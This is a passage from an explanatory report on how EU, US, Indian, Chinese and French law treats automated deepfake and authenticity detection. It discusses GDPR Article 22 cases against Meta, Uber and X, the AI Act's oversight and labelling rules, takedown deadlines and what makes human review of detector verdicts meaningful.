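Many authenticity verdicts may be too minor for Article 22. In June 2024, the Court of Appeal in Ghent ruled on a Belgian politician's dispute with Meta, which had deleted posts, put warnings on the politician's Facebook page and quietly reduced the page's reach. Meta could show that a person had been involved in only one sanction. The court held that deleting posts and adding warnings did not affect the politician significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but that reducing the page's reach did, because politicians depend on spreading their message (Stolle, 2024, *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning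 a politician by META*).

On this reasoning, a wrong "AI-generated" label on a holiday video would not be covered by Article 22, but sharply reducing the reach of a candidate's genuine videos before an election could be. Article 22 might also apply when a decision causes lost income, for example if a detector removes a musician's tracks from recommendations, though the Ghent court didn't consider that. The court also stressed that its judgment does not automatically extend to other disputes.

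The warnings were still unlawful because Facebook's terms didn't provide for them and Meta hadn't properly told users about its automated decisions. A platform that wants to label suspected fakes in Belgium would be wise to cover the labels in its terms first.

Even a serious decision can be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the affected person must at least be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Meta had a contract with the politician but could not rely on the contract exception, because it had offered no way to contest the reduced reach.

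The GDPR is therefore similar to the DSA. It prohibits some automated decisions in principle, even if the person affected doesn't object, but the most common exceptions allow them with human intervention on request.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks with the European Parliament come next. The present Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

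### The AI Act and high-risk detectors

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest to requiring an operator. Under Article 14, the maker of a "high-risk" system must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it runs. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, though the experiments with deepfake advice suggest that awareness alone won't reduce it much.

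Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to step in, with measures that depend on the risk, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each verdict. The one exception is for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick faces out of a crowd. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not extend this requirement to media detectors.

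Whether a detector is high-risk depends mostly on Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, listed deepfake detection by police separately. The final law dropped that entry but kept a broader one for systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Another entry covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts.

| Who uses the detector | High-risk under the AI Act? |
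|---|---|
| A platform, to moderate uploads | No, the list doesn't include it |
| A newsroom, to check a clip | No |
| Police or prosecutors, to assess a recording in a criminal case | Probably |
| A judge, to help establish the facts | Probably |
| A defence lawyer or a party in a civil case | Probably not, unless acting for the court or the police |

The same program can thus be high-risk in a police station and unregulated in a defence lawyer's office. The classification depends on the purpose the program's maker intended, so a company that sells a detector to newsrooms doesn't fall under the rules merely because a police officer tries it.

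A maker can also argue that its system falls under an Annex III entry but poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. That argument might be fair for a program that sorts a seized phone's videos into viewing order for an examiner, but it is less convincing for one that writes a conclusion a prosecutor may act on without calling an examiner.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in late July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists law enforcement among the postponed uses. Systems already on the market by then may get more time under a separate grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on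 AI has been published*. For at least another year, European police can therefore use a deepfake detector without complying with Article 14, although the EU's data protection law for policing and each country's criminal procedure still apply.

### Labels and human review

The labelling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies that make AI generators must mark the output so that machines can recognise it as AI-generated. The deadline for generators already on the market was 2 December. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in the course of their work must disclose that it is artificial.

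Human review matters here in only one place. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduces a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The European Office of Cyprus' summary, *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, describes a duty to label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest where there was "no human review or editorial control". A broadcaster could easily misread this to mean that a deepfake needs no label if an editor has approved it.

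The human-review exception in Article 50(4) applies only to text, as Compliance Hub also reads it. An AI-written news article needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A deepfake video needs a label even if an editor has reviewed it, although the disclosure can be more discreet for satire and fiction. The distinction makes sense because an editor can correct a false sentence, but an editor's approval doesn't make viewers any less likely to believe that the person in a deepfake really spoke.

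The code also encourages platforms to preserve the machine-readable marks in uploaded files, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*. If they do, software can settle more cases without a person. Preserving the marks won't help with the worst cases, because someone who wants to deceive people can remove them before uploading. Slaughter and May expect disputes about who is liable when marks are removed.

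### Deadlines that favour automation

Outside the EU, several newer laws push platforms towards automatic decisions without mentioning human review.

| Law | What a platform must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | Remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, and look for identical copies | 48 hours |
| Amended IT rules (India, 2026) | Remove unlawful content after a court or government order | 3 hours |
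| Amended IT rules (India, 2026) | Act on complaints about intimate or impersonating images | 2 hours |
| Labelling measures (China, 2025) | Check files for AI marks and label them | No fixed number of hours |

The Take It Down Act's removal duty has applied since May 2026. It covers both real intimate images posted without consent and realistic fakes, so a platform usually doesn't need to determine which it has. This is sensible because both kinds of image harm the victim, and it spares victims from having to prove that a picture is fake.

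The platform still has to judge whether the request is valid, but the law makes leaving an image up too long much riskier for it than removing a lawful one. The Federal Trade Commission can take action if the platform misses the deadline, but the law protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. It also doesn't have to give the uploader a hearing. Suppose a platform considers a missed deadline 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal. By the threshold rule, it should remove anything that has more than a 1% chance of being covered, so a careful reviewer would be of little use to it.

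India's deadlines are much shorter than the American law's. A reviewer can look at an image in a couple of minutes, but the platform also needs someone awake who understands the language and the context. The two-and-a-half-day wait in the imaginary platform's backlog would miss even the American deadline.

India also requires large platforms to ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and to verify the answer with technical measures. Platforms can't check millions of declarations by hand, so in practice they have to run a detector, whatever its error rate. The detector may flag an upload even when the user honestly answered "no", and the platform risks losing its legal protection if it knowingly lets unlabelled material through.

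China's measures, in force since September 2025, handle uncertainty better. If a file's metadata records that AI made it, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no such record but the user declares it, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it labels the file as suspected. Readers can therefore tell a metadata record from a detector's guess, which they can't do with Meta's single "AI Info" label. Software can still assign all three labels without human review, and a false "suspected" label could seriously harm a news photographer.

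The EU also acts against intimate deepfakes at an earlier stage. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### Identity checks

Banks and companies that issue electronic signatures have to decide whether a new customer's face video is genuine. The customer films their face and an identity document, and the company checks that the two match and that a live person is in front of the camera. A fraudster may hold up a mask or a screen, or feed a deepfake straight into the video stream.

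Two sets of rules for identity checks differ on whether a human operator must make the decision. ETSI TS 119 461, a European technical standard, allows manual, mixed and fully automated operation when the customer goes through the process without a live agent. It mainly specifies what the check must achieve, including detecting faked faces. Under France's stricter PVID scheme, run by the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, software runs tests, but a trained operator must examine each case and decide it, either during a live call or afterwards from the recording. In the terms used for media detectors, this is mandatory review, and usually also advised review.

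France can require this because identity checks are much easier to staff than moderation. A provider with 5,000 checks a day, at two minutes each, would need about 28 people. The customer is cooperating, so the reviewer can ask them to turn their head or start again, and can compare their face with a document. A wrongly rejected customer can try again or visit a branch, whereas a witness whose video a platform has blocked may have no second chance.

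PVID's rule guarantees human review, but as with media detectors, whether the operator improves the result depends on how their judgment combines with the software's. If a customer must pass both, the operator can only reduce the number of fakes that get through. If the operator can overrule the software's rejections, a persuasive fake might have a better chance of getting through than it would against the software alone.

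### What makes review meaningful

In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, European data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human oversight. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. UK law now includes a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act also requires that the people overseeing them have training and support.

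For someone reviewing a detector's verdicts, *authority* means being able to overturn a "fake" verdict without asking permission or being penalized for it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on agreeing with the detector has very little authority.

*Competence* is harder to establish for media than for loans. A bank employee can learn what makes a borrower reliable, but many people can't spot a good deepfake however hard they look. If an organisation's reviewers score no better than chance on recent fakes, giving them authority doesn't make their review meaningful.

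*Information* includes more than the score. The reviewer of a street video also needs the best available copy, the uploader's explanation and a way to search for other footage.

The law sets no minimum review time. A fixed minimum would be a poor test, because a looping picture takes a moment to recognise and a subtle edit may take an hour. But reviewers can't consider all the relevant data in a second.

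These four tests concern how the reviewer works, so a reviewer could pass them all and still make a good detector's results less accurate.

The organisation generally has to prove that its human review was real. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers for suspected fraud. Meta had the same difficulty in court in Ghent. A policy document that promises human review won't help if there is no evidence that anyone carried it out.

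The person affected may be able to obtain those traces. According to Pinsent Masons, the Amsterdam district court in the data-access part of the Mekić case ordered X to explain its automated decision and disclose records from Guano, its internal log of moderation actions. X handed over the notes with large parts blacked out as trade secrets. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal read the originals and rejected most of the deletions because X had claimed only general risks. X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots. The court did not extend this protection to records of how long a human reviewer spent on a case, which may be the most revealing entries in the log.
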